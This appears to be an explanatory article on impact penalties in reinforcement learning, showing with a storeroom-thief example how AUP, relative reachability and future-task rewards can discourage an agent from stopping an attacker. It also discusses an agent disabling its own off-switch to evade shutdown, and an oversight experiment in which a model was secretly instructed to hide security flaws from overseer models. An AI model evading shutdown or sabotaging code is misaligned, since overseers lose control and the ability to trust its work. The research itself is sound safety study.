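# When impact penalties protect an attacker: which formulas fail and how to repair them

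## What an impact penalty is and how it can shield an attacker

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when the agent changes what it or someone else can still achieve in its environment. Designers add such penalties to prevent accidental damage. For example, a robot that loses reward for closing off options has a reason to walk round a vase instead of breaking it. But the penalty can also protect an attacker, meaning any human or artificial agent that wrongfully harms someone else in pursuing its goal. Stopping a theft removes the thief's option to steal, so if the penalty covers the thief's options, the agent may get more reward by not intervening.

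Suppose a robot looks after a storeroom and controls the lock on its only door. The owner is away, and a thief is coming to steal a parcel the owner keeps there. If the robot does nothing, the thief will take the parcel and leave. The robot can lock the door before the thief gets in, which protects the parcel and prevents the thief from doing only this one thing. Or it can wait until the thief is inside and then lock the door, which also keeps the parcel in the room but prevents the thief from going home or doing anything else outside.

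Most owners would want the robot to lock the thief out. Whether a robot with an impact penalty does so depends on features of the formula that its designer probably chose to prevent accidents such as broken vases. No published experiment appears to test such a robot against a thief, so any conclusions about the storeroom are deduced from published formulas.

### States, rewards and attainable utility

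The formulas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. A state describes the environment at one moment, including where the robot, the thief and the parcel are and whether the door is open. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning the key. Doing nothing usually counts as an action too. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer's rule assigns to that step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities for several actions, to every state.

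To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect to collect. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, a paper on agents that take account of others, write the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each later step, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The optimal value function gives the same sum for the best policy.

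Attainable utility is that optimal value for a particular goal, meaning how well an agent could do at the goal from the present state if it tried. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the term for goals that the agent may never pursue. In the storeroom, the thief's attainable utility for the goal "have the parcel" is high while the door is open and drops when the robot locks it. Locking the thief out doesn't change the thief's attainable utility for "get home", but locking the thief in sharply reduces it. Neither value depends on who owns the parcel.

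Discounting makes the measure sensitive to delay as well as to loss. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who designed several of these penalties, gave the example of a mended vase in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). If someone can glue the broken vase back together, an intact vase is still reachable, but it takes more steps, so its discounted reachability is lower than if the robot had gone around it. By the same reasoning, a lock that only slows the thief down lowers the thief's attainable utility a little.

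### Why designers penalise side effects

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path, so it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalize knocking over the vase, but the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so the agent will damage any of it for a tiny gain on the task. The post *test cases for impact regularisation methods* treats the vase as the minimum test that any proposed measure has to pass.

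Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already described how such lists grow. A designer who adds "don't kill anyone" to the goal must next rule out imprisoning people, then reducing their happiness or liberty, and the list gets longer as the AI becomes more powerful. They proposed replacing the list with a general penalty for large effects.

Turner and colleagues worry instead that the designer will get the reward wrong and need to correct it. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, correcting its reward later won't undo the damage. But a robot that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has specified it yet. In their small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to produce this cautious behaviour.

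These arguments assume that side effects tend to be bad because they disturb a state of affairs that people have already arranged to suit themselves, an assumption that Amodei and colleagues state openly. It fits a theft in progress poorly, because the thief has arranged the course of events that the robot would disturb, and the owner would welcome the disturbance. Amodei and colleagues also call side effects a proxy for harm to others, and note that an effect everyone likes need not be avoided. But the owner would like the thief to be locked out and the thief would not, and counting open and closed options cannot settle whose view should prevail.

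Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without incorporating some human values. She gave an example, which she credited to Armstrong, of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water was special, though the physical event is much the same in both cases. She thought a designer could put human preferences into the weights on different options, or into the way the measure represents the world. She conceded that this might be no easier than teaching the agent human values directly, but thought a separate penalty could at least make the reward easier to inspect. The thief's lost opportunity raises the same problem, because whether that loss should count depends on human values.

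### The four choices in every penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a form that covers most of the published proposals. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \beta \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big).$$

The first term is the task reward. In the second, $s$ is the state that the agent's action produced, $s'$ is the baseline state, and $V_x$ measures how much someone can achieve, with $x$ ranging over the goals or people that count. The function $f$ converts each difference in $V_x$ between the two states into a penalty, and $\beta$ and $w_x$ are weights. A designer using this formula has to decide whose abilities $V_x$ measures, what $s'$ is, whether $f$ penalizes gains, and how large the weights are.

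The original proposals measured the agent's own abilities. They penalise breaking a vase because the robot can then no longer reach a state in which the vase is intact. Such a penalty helps a thief only by accident, for instance when locking the door would also shut the robot off from somewhere it could have gone. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object that an agent can keep all its own options and still ruin other people's, so they measure the future returns that others in the environment can expect. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) likewise measures a bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's actions influence what happens next. In one of its examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the manager's colleagues cannot organise their own work. The measure ignores what the bystander is trying to do, so it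 can be used when the assistant does not know the bystander's goals, but it would also treat a thief at the door like any other bystander.

The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty counts every change from that state against the agent, whoever caused it. As Amodei and colleagues warned, the agent then resists natural change and other people's actions. Krakovna's example is a robot that takes a sandwich away from a hungry person because eating it would remove all the options that involve a sandwich. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) calls this interference, which it defines as departing from the baseline for a purpose other than the assigned task. The usual fix is an inaction baseline, which compares the result with what would have happened had the agent done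 nothing. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to stop the person from eating, but it also gives the agent no reason to stop the thief from taking the parcel, because the theft would have happened anyway.

A losses-only penalty ignores gains, while an absolute-change penalty counts gains and losses alike. The reason to penalize gains is less obvious, but Turner and colleagues chose to penalize both because of the off-switch. If the designers are about to shut down a faulty agent, it can hide and so keep abilities that it would otherwise have lost, and a losses-only penalty would not count that gain. The drawback of penalizing both is that the agent also loses reward for doing good. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an imagined chemical plant whose AI controller finds a way to capture carbon dioxide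 at no cost; a penalty on all change would discourage this. In the storeroom, an absolute-change penalty that covers both people can penalize the robot twice for turning the key, once for what the thief loses and once for what the owner keeps.

The weights set how much all this counts relative to the task. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a good weight stops the agent from breaking the vase to save a little time but still lets it break eggs to make an omelette. Lindner and colleagues point out that such a weight can be hard to find, because a designer who starts high and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The weight can also differ from person to person. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give every other agent its own caring coefficient, which sets how much that agent's expected future return counts in the acting agent's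 reward. The designer need not set the thief's coefficient equal to the owner's.

Most of this work uses small simulated worlds. For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly looked for unwanted changes at the evaluation stage, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is an exception that gives a rough idea of the trade-off in practice. In its experiment, language-model agents grant one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the experiment's "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the reduction in harm came from helping less. The experiment had no attacker, but a penalty that makes agents less willing to do a colleague a favour could plausibly make them less willing to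 defend that colleague.

### Reluctance, indifference and assistance

A penalty can favour the thief through three separate faults, and each calls for a different repair.

Reluctance means that the robot loses reward for stopping the thief. It arises when the formula counts the thief's abilities and treats the blocked theft as a loss like any other. A reluctant robot may still stop the thief if its task reward is large enough. If the owner has assigned it to guard the parcel, it turns the key when the reward for a safe parcel exceeds the weighted penalty for obstructing the thief. Otherwise it stands by.

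Under indifference, the penalty gives the robot no reason to stop the thief, although it may not hold the robot back either. The main source of this indifference is the inaction baseline. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but they hold that the agent does not cause those outcomes, so they are not its side effects. Limiting the penalty in this way is defensible for a robot that sweeps floors. It becomes a fault when the designer relies on the penalty to make the robot protect other people's interests, because the penalty leaves out the owner's loss. A guard robot's task reward can give it a reason to stop the thief, but a cleaning robot in the next room has no such reason, because its task has nothing to do with parcels.

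Assistance is the worst of the three because the robot earns reward for making the theft easier. The basic formula in *Be Considerate* adds other agents' expected returns to the acting agent's reward, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that it encourages active help as well as the avoidance of harm. Such help is desirable when the other agents are workers who will need the tools next. But if a thief has a positive caring coefficient, propping the door open raises the robot's reward unless the owner's expected loss is larger than the thief's gain after each is multiplied by that agent's coefficient. A losses-only penalty with an inaction baseline gives no credit for such help, so a formula can produce reluctance without assistance.

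A reviewer can separate the faults by setting the task reward to zero and comparing scores. The robot is reluctant if locking the thief out scores below doing nothing, and indifferent if the two score the same. The formula rewards assistance if opening a door that would otherwise have stayed shut scores above leaving it alone. Krakovna and colleagues use the same test to define an incentive to interfere, which exists if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero. By that definition, a sweeping robot with a reason to lock out the thief has an incentive to interfere, just as it would if it had a reason to take the diner's food.

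### When a penalty should hold a guard back

Removing every penalty for acting against a thief would be a poor repair. A robot rewarded only for the parcel would have no reason to avoid harming the thief, just as the robot rewarded only for the box had no reason to avoid breaking the vase. It might lock the thief in, or do something worse, if that were slightly quicker or more reliable than locking the thief out.

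Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, consider an AI that could restrain a person who, according to its world model, might commit a crime. The benefit is debatable, perhaps slightly positive, while the impact on the person is large, so they conclude that the AI should leave the person alone. This reasoning depends on uncertainty about whether the person will commit the crime. In the storeroom example, the thief's intention is given, so a robot that stands by for these reasons fails the owner. Real guards are seldom that certain. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the penalty's weight as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward may be, and a guard that may mistake visitors for thieves is a good candidate for a substantial weight.

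Locking a visitor in by mistake does more harm than locking one out by mistake. If the visitor turns out to be a courier, a lock-out means a second trip, while a lock-in means that the robot has imprisoned someone who came to deliver a parcel. Even when the visitor is a thief, the lock-out only prevents a theft that the thief had no right to commit, whereas the lock-in also takes away the thief's freedom to leave. A penalty that was large for the lock-in and small or zero for the lock-out would be working as intended.

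## Penalties on the agent's own options

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) reduces an agent's reward when an action changes the agent's own ability to pursue a set of goals. Turner proposed it in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and Turner and colleagues simplified it a year later in *Conservative Agency*. The formula does not include other people's abilities, so the robot loses no reward for the thief's lost opportunity. But it can still lose reward for stopping the theft, because the robot itself could use the saved parcel.

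Turner chose to measure the agent's abilities rather than people's partly for convenience. The 2018 post starts from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals. It uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in because people's are complicated to formalize. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Turner said that a designer knows which actions a robot can take, whereas a person's possible actions are hard to quantify. Turner also said that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. That argument holds only if the robot's abilities change along with people's, and Turner granted that they don't always.

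### The formula step by step

The designer first supplies some auxiliary goals, each a reward function $R_i$, which serve only to measure what the robot could do.

For each goal the robot estimates a Q-value, $Q_i(s,a)$, which is the goal's attainable utility in state $s$ if the robot's first move is $a$. One of the possible moves is the no-op, $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up how far the action's Q-values lie from those of the no-op:

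$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so this is an absolute-change penalty. The robot repeats the comparison at every step, starting from its current state.

Q-values have no natural unit. Doubling every number in an auxiliary reward function doubles its Q-values but leaves the goal the same. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a scaling term. In their experiments this is the robot's total ability after a no-op:

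$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The scaling gives $\lambda$ a fairly intuitive meaning. In most of the test environments, finishing the task ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero. The penalty for finishing then equalled the scaling term, so the agent received a reward of $1-\lambda$. Agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished the task.

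Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, and no action has a negative penalty. So if the task reward is zero, no action can score above doing nothing, and AUP cannot reward the robot for helping a thief. However, it can penalize the robot for stopping one.

### Tests in five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. They drew 30 random auxiliary goals for each trial and set $\lambda$ to 0.67. The full version of AUP planned several steps ahead with a perfect model of its environment. Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no penalty, a version that looked only one step ahead when computing the penalty, and a losses-only version.

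| Grid world | What the agent should not do | No penalty | One-step AUP | Losses-only AUP | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bump into a person who is pacing | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disable its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
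| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later ran experiments in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects.

Of the five worlds, Offset is the most like the storeroom case. The vase will disappear at the end of the belt unless the agent acts, just as the parcel will disappear unless the robot acts, and the AUP agent does rescue the vase. But it earns a task reward of 1 for doing so. In Interference, the agent earns nothing for stopping the pallet and leaves it alone, which is right because the pallet is supposed to arrive. None of the five worlds contains a loss that people would want the agent to prevent but that its task reward doesn't cover,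 as when a cleaning robot sees a thief at the storeroom door.

### The storeroom at the last possible moment

Suppose the thief is about to step inside and the robot can lock the door now or not at all. The robot has two auxiliary goals, "use the parcel" and "go through the door". The values below are invented for illustration.

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value after a no-op | Q-value after locking | Change |
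|---|---|---|---|
| Use the parcel | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Go through the door | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

If the robot does nothing, the thief takes the parcel and the robot can no longer use it. If the robot locks the door, it keeps the parcel but has to unlock the door before going out. The absolute change is 1.1, of which 0.9 comes from saving the parcel and 0.2 from having to unlock the door. A penalty that counts only losses would be 0.2.

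The scaling term is 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, so the scaled penalty is 1.375. At the experiments' weight of 0.67, the weighted penalty for locking the door is 0.92. A guard robot that gets a reward of 1 for a safe parcel would still lock the door, with a net gain of only 0.08, but at any weight above about 0.73 it would do nothing. In the losses-only version the weighted penalty is 0.17, well below the guard's reward. A cleaning robot that gets no reward for a safe parcel does nothing under both versions.

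Scaling makes the problem worse. With no thief, "use the parcel" is worth 0.9 whether or not the robot locks the door. The penalty is then 0.2 and the scaling term 1.7, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.12. When there is a thief outside, the scaled penalty for locking the door is nearly twelve times as large, because the coming theft both increases the measured change and reduces the scaling term that divides it.

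The robot's abilities are a good stand-in for the owner's here, since both can use the parcel if the door is locked and neither can if the thief takes it. The penalty is so large because saving the parcel makes a big difference to the owner, and AUP penalizes big differences. The designer could delete "use the parcel" from the auxiliary goals, which would leave only the penalty for the door. But then the robot wouldn't be penalized for crushing the parcel. With random auxiliary goals, the designer doesn't control how much the parcel affects the penalty.

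### Why locking earlier can cost less

With a one-step comparison, most of the penalty disappears if the robot acts one step earlier. The Q-value of a no-op is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. While the thief is still a step away from the door, a robot trying to use the parcel could do nothing now and lock the door on the next step. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the Q-value for "use the parcel" is 0.9 if the robot locks the door now and about 0.896 if it waits a step. The penalty for saving the parcel falls from 0.9 to 0.004, so a guard robot that plans ahead would lock the door early.

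Turner and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because an agent can evade shutdown in the same way. In their example, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch at the first step, the unscaled penalty is only 1, because it could still have disabled the switch after one no-op. Comparing against actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor. One-step AUP failed the Correction test for this reason.

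Their remedy is to simulate further ahead. The agent compares taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. The simulations ran to the ninth step in the experiments. In the storeroom case, this remedy restores the full penalty whenever the theft would be over by the end of the simulation. The robot could then save the parcel with a small penalty only by locking the door so early that the simulation would end before the theft.

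### Should a penalty count gains?

Almost all the agent's reluctance in the worked case comes from counting a gain as an impact. The results table supports the off-switch argument for counting gains, because the agent penalized only for losses failed Correction.

Turner's 2018 post gives a broader reason for penalizing gains as well as losses. An action can use up resources, which reduces what the agent can do later, or it can put the agent in a better position to achieve almost anything. A penalty that counted only losses would let a powerful agent with the wrong goals accumulate power freely. The post also proves that if the auxiliary goals include every computable goal, the agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. Under that version, a guard whose goal is to keep the parcel safe is always penalized for saving it.

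One reply is that locking the door does not make the robot more powerful. It could use the parcel before the thief arrived and can still use it afterwards, so the "gain" appears only because the formula compares the result with a theft. This is a fair description of the storeroom, but it applies equally to the off-switch. An agent that disables the switch also only prevents someone from taking away an ability it already had. The difference is that the designers are entitled to switch the agent off and the thief is not entitled to the parcel, and the formula does not represent entitlement.

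Another reply is that losses-only AUP passed the other four tests, including both that involved ordinary damage. A designer of a guard robot might reasonably accept a losses-only penalty and protect the off-switch by some other means. Those means would have to work on their own, because the penalty would no longer give the robot any reason to accept shutdown.

Turner later experimented with a change in the opposite direction, dropping the auxiliary goals and penalizing only increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own task, on the theory that an agent seeks power in order to do its task better. This version would work badly for a guard robot. If the task is to keep the parcel safe, locking the door at the last moment greatly improves the robot's prospects compared with a no-op, so the penalty is roughly $\lambda$, about the maximum the formula normally gives.

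The case for counting gains also depends on how much protection the penalty would provide against a powerful agent. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner asks whether designers can limit impact and power-seeking without first fully solving alignment. In the AXRP interview, Turner was less hopeful about using AUP this way than when the research began. Even if a designer could set the permitted impact exactly, competing firms would be under pressure to set it a little higher.

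### Warning of a disaster and causing one

A critic of the 2018 post argued that an AUP agent may warn people of a natural disaster only if it may also cause one. Suppose people will avert the disaster only if the agent warns them, and the disaster would affect the agent's own abilities. When a disaster is coming, a no-op leads to disaster and a warning leads to safety. When none is coming, a no-op leads to safety and sabotage leads to disaster. The penalty uses the absolute difference between the two outcomes, which is the same in both situations, so any limit that permits the warning also permits the sabotage.

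The storeroom example has the same symmetry, but the scaling term makes the penalty larger for saving the parcel than for destroying it. If the robot destroys the parcel on a quiet day, it loses 0.9 of ability. Dividing that by the scaling term of 1.7 gives a scaled penalty of 0.53. Saving the parcel from the thief had a scaled penalty of 1.375, more than twice as much. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to scale by the penalty of some mild action. If that number stayed fixed, the parcel would count equally in both cases.

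Turner replied that the task reward breaks the symmetry, because an agent whose task is to prevent disasters earns nothing by causing them. People could also shut the agent down, so it would tend to avoid acts that might lead them to do so. Turner suggested that they leave the agent running if it failed to prevent a disaster and switch it off if it caused one. The critic answered that designers add impact penalties in case a harmful act turns out to be an unforeseen way of earning task reward, so they cannot rely on that reward to keep the agent safe. An agent might also cause a disaster without anyone noticing.

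The critic has the stronger argument about the penalty itself. In Turner's reply, everything that favours the warning comes from the task reward or from supervision. Turner's rule for shutting agents down would also let a robot that watched repeated thefts keep operating.

Turner did not think large-scale protection was a job for a low-impact agent, and preferred to use such an agent as an adviser on designing a more suitable one. Turner later conceded that AUP, which is meant to stop bad agents from gaining the power to do harm, equally impedes a well-meaning agent that needs power to stop a dangerous agent.

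### The same penalty in AI oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. Their system replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be weaker models or any other source of numerical scores. A primary agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score $U$. The overseers score them too, and the penalty is the total distance between an action's scores and those of a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing:

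$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|.$$

The system picks the action with the highest $U - \lambda_t\Delta$. It has no scaling term, because it adjusts the weight after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm just observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious when harm is above $\alpha$ and less cautious when it is below. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm settles at or below $\alpha$ in the long run if the baseline action is harmless and every alternative to it has some penalty.

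The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. The low-effort patch served as the baseline. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project.

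| Selection rule | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Penalty, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Penalty, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the low-effort patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The system also worked in text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. There the five overseers judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, with a 10% target, the system cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

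A third experiment compared the method with fixed-weight AUP. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Each auxiliary goal was to avoid harming one of the species. When both methods caused harm on about 22–23% of steps, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed weight.

These results are good evidence that the penalty can restrain a harmful agent. They do not test an agent that has to restrain someone else, and the formula would penalize it for doing so. If ten overseers each give 0.5 to standing by, 0.9 to locking out the thief and 0.1 to smashing up the storeroom, then locking the door and smashing up the room both have a penalty of 4. The robot is penalized as much for the action every overseer approves of as for the one they all disapprove of. In the software experiment, a patch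 also lost points for being better than the baseline in the reviewers' judgment. This may explain some of the drop in problems solved, but the published figures do not separate it from the other causes.

Adjusting $\lambda$ automatically could make matters worse. If the designer counts a theft as harm and the baseline is standing by, the baseline is no longer harmless, so the proof does not apply. Each successful theft then raises $\lambda$, which makes the robot less likely to stop the next one.

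A different baseline would avoid this. In the MACHIAVELLI games, which have no option to do nothing, Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline. They also tried four baselines on the software problems, including the action with the highest average score from the overseers, and all four kept the rate of flawed patches within 1.1 percentage points of a 10% target. If the storeroom robot used the highest-scoring action as its baseline and the overseers rated locking the door best, the robot would receive no penalty for locking it and would be penalized for standing by.

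## The baseline: why a thief and a diner look the same

The inaction baseline that protects a diner's food also gives a robot no incentive to stop a thief. AUP uses a version of this baseline, but most of the robot's reluctance in AUP's worked case came from penalizing gains as well as losses. Relative reachability and the future-task reward, both developed by Krakovna's group at DeepMind, penalize only losses, but they don't give a robot a reason to lock the thief out either.

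### Counting what the agent can still reach

Relative reachability measures how many states an agent can still get to, and how quickly. In the paper that introduced the stepwise version, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. With a discount factor below 1, it shrinks with every extra step. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state $s'$:

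$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and the maximum discards any gains.

A room with two vases has four states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. Without discounting, an agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty whether one vase is broken or both, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the other.

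### The future-task reward

Krakovna's group later derived almost the same measure from a reason for caring about side effects. People may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards, such as put flowers in the vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra reward for how well it could do at an unknown next task. Each possible task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that this task comes next. In state $s$ the extra reward is

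$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = D(s)\,\beta \sum_i V_i(s)\,F(i), \qquad \text{where } V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

$N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal $i$ from state $s$, so $V_i$ is its attainable utility for that goal. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. $D$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. The experiments use a uniform $F$, so every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

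An agent with this reward gains by keeping tasks possible, so it also gains by stopping other people from making them impossible. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with two abstract states, which can stand for a sandwich on a plate and a sandwich that someone has eaten. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from the first state to the second and never returns. The agent can also hold the world in the first state, from which it can reach both goals. It scores higher by intervening whenever

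$$F(\text{on the plate}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten}).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would leave the diner alone only if "eaten" were at least 100 times as likely a goal as "on the plate".

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The algorithm runs that policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has acted, which gives the baseline state $s'$. Two imaginary agents then attempt the next task, one from the real state $s$ and a reference agent from $s'$. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both have reached the goal, so the slower one determines the value. In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, each task counts as

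$$V_i(s,s') = \min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big).$$

If the diner has eaten the sandwich in the baseline state, the reference agent can do nothing with it, so the real agent gets no credit for saving it. In deterministic worlds, the incentives are the same as with relative reachability, because the loss $\max(0, V_i(s')-V_i(s))$ equals $V_i(s')$ minus the minimum above, and the agent cannot change $V_i(s')$.

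The storeroom example shows how this minimum affects a robot acting as a guard. Suppose that if the robot does nothing, the thief will have the parcel by the time of the comparison. If the robot locks the door, the thief may leave for good or wait outside. If the thief waits, the robot could still bring about the theft in two steps. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 and leaves out the weights.

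| Goal | Robot stands by | Locks door, thief waits | Locks door, thief leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel on the shelf | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 |
| Thief has the parcel | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0.98, 1) = 0.98 | min(0, 1) = 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

The robot earns nothing for saving the parcel, and locking the door loses it reward because the goal "thief has the parcel" becomes harder to reach, so it has an incentive not to lock the door. The loss is greatest when locking the door ends the threat altogether. A more detailed model wouldn't weaken this effect, because the goals are complete states of the world, and after a theft that nobody can undo, the parcel is gone in every state the reference agent can reach.

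### Proving that the agent won't interfere

To define an interference incentive precisely, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero and add up the extra reward that a policy $\pi$ would collect from the starting state:

$$W_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{T} r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T)\right].$$

An interference incentive exists if some policy has a higher value of $W$ than the baseline policy $\pi'$. Their Proposition 2 states that in a deterministic environment no policy does:

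$$W_{\pi}(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The proof compares the two policies on each task at each step. Under any policy, the credit for task $i$ is the smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(s')$, so it cannot exceed $V_i(s')$. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so its credit is exactly $V_i(s')$. The baseline policy therefore does at least as well on every task at every step. Weighting the credits by the probabilities $F(i)$ and adding them up preserves this inequality, so the result holds for every choice of $F$.

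### The Sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baseline in a grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The fastest route leaves the sushi on the belt, but a longer one removes it.

The agents learned by trial and error over 50,000 episodes. Some calculated the future-task reward exactly, and others estimated it with a small neural network, which is less accurate but can handle larger worlds. For the exact agents, the experimenters chose the largest $\beta$ that still let the agent earn its full task reward. For the approximate agents, the threshold was 90% of that reward. The table shows how many times per episode each agent interfered with the sushi, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes.

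| Extra reward | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent with no extra reward never interfered. Neither did one rewarded for being able to return to the starting state, but that result is uninformative. As Krakovna told AXRP, the agent can never return to that state in this world, so the extra reward never varies.

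The baseline didn't weaken the protection against ordinary damage. In worlds with a vase in the agent's path or boxes it could trap in corners, agents with and without the baseline caused the same number of side effects on average. Based on these results, a designer would have good reason to include the baseline.

### Replacing the diner with a thief

Now suppose the dish is a parcel and the person at the end of the belt is a thief. The belt, the agent's actions and the goal square are unchanged. Every action has the same result and earns the same reward, so the agent learns the same behaviour. The exact agent with a baseline, which behaved perfectly in the restaurant, lets the thief take the parcel in every episode. The exact agent without a baseline, which always took the diner's food, always saves the parcel. The approximate agent with a baseline occasionally saves the parcel, but only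 because its estimates are inaccurate.

Krakovna and colleagues make a similar substitution in an appendix, where the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent's reason to save the vase is a task reward, as in AUP's Offset test.

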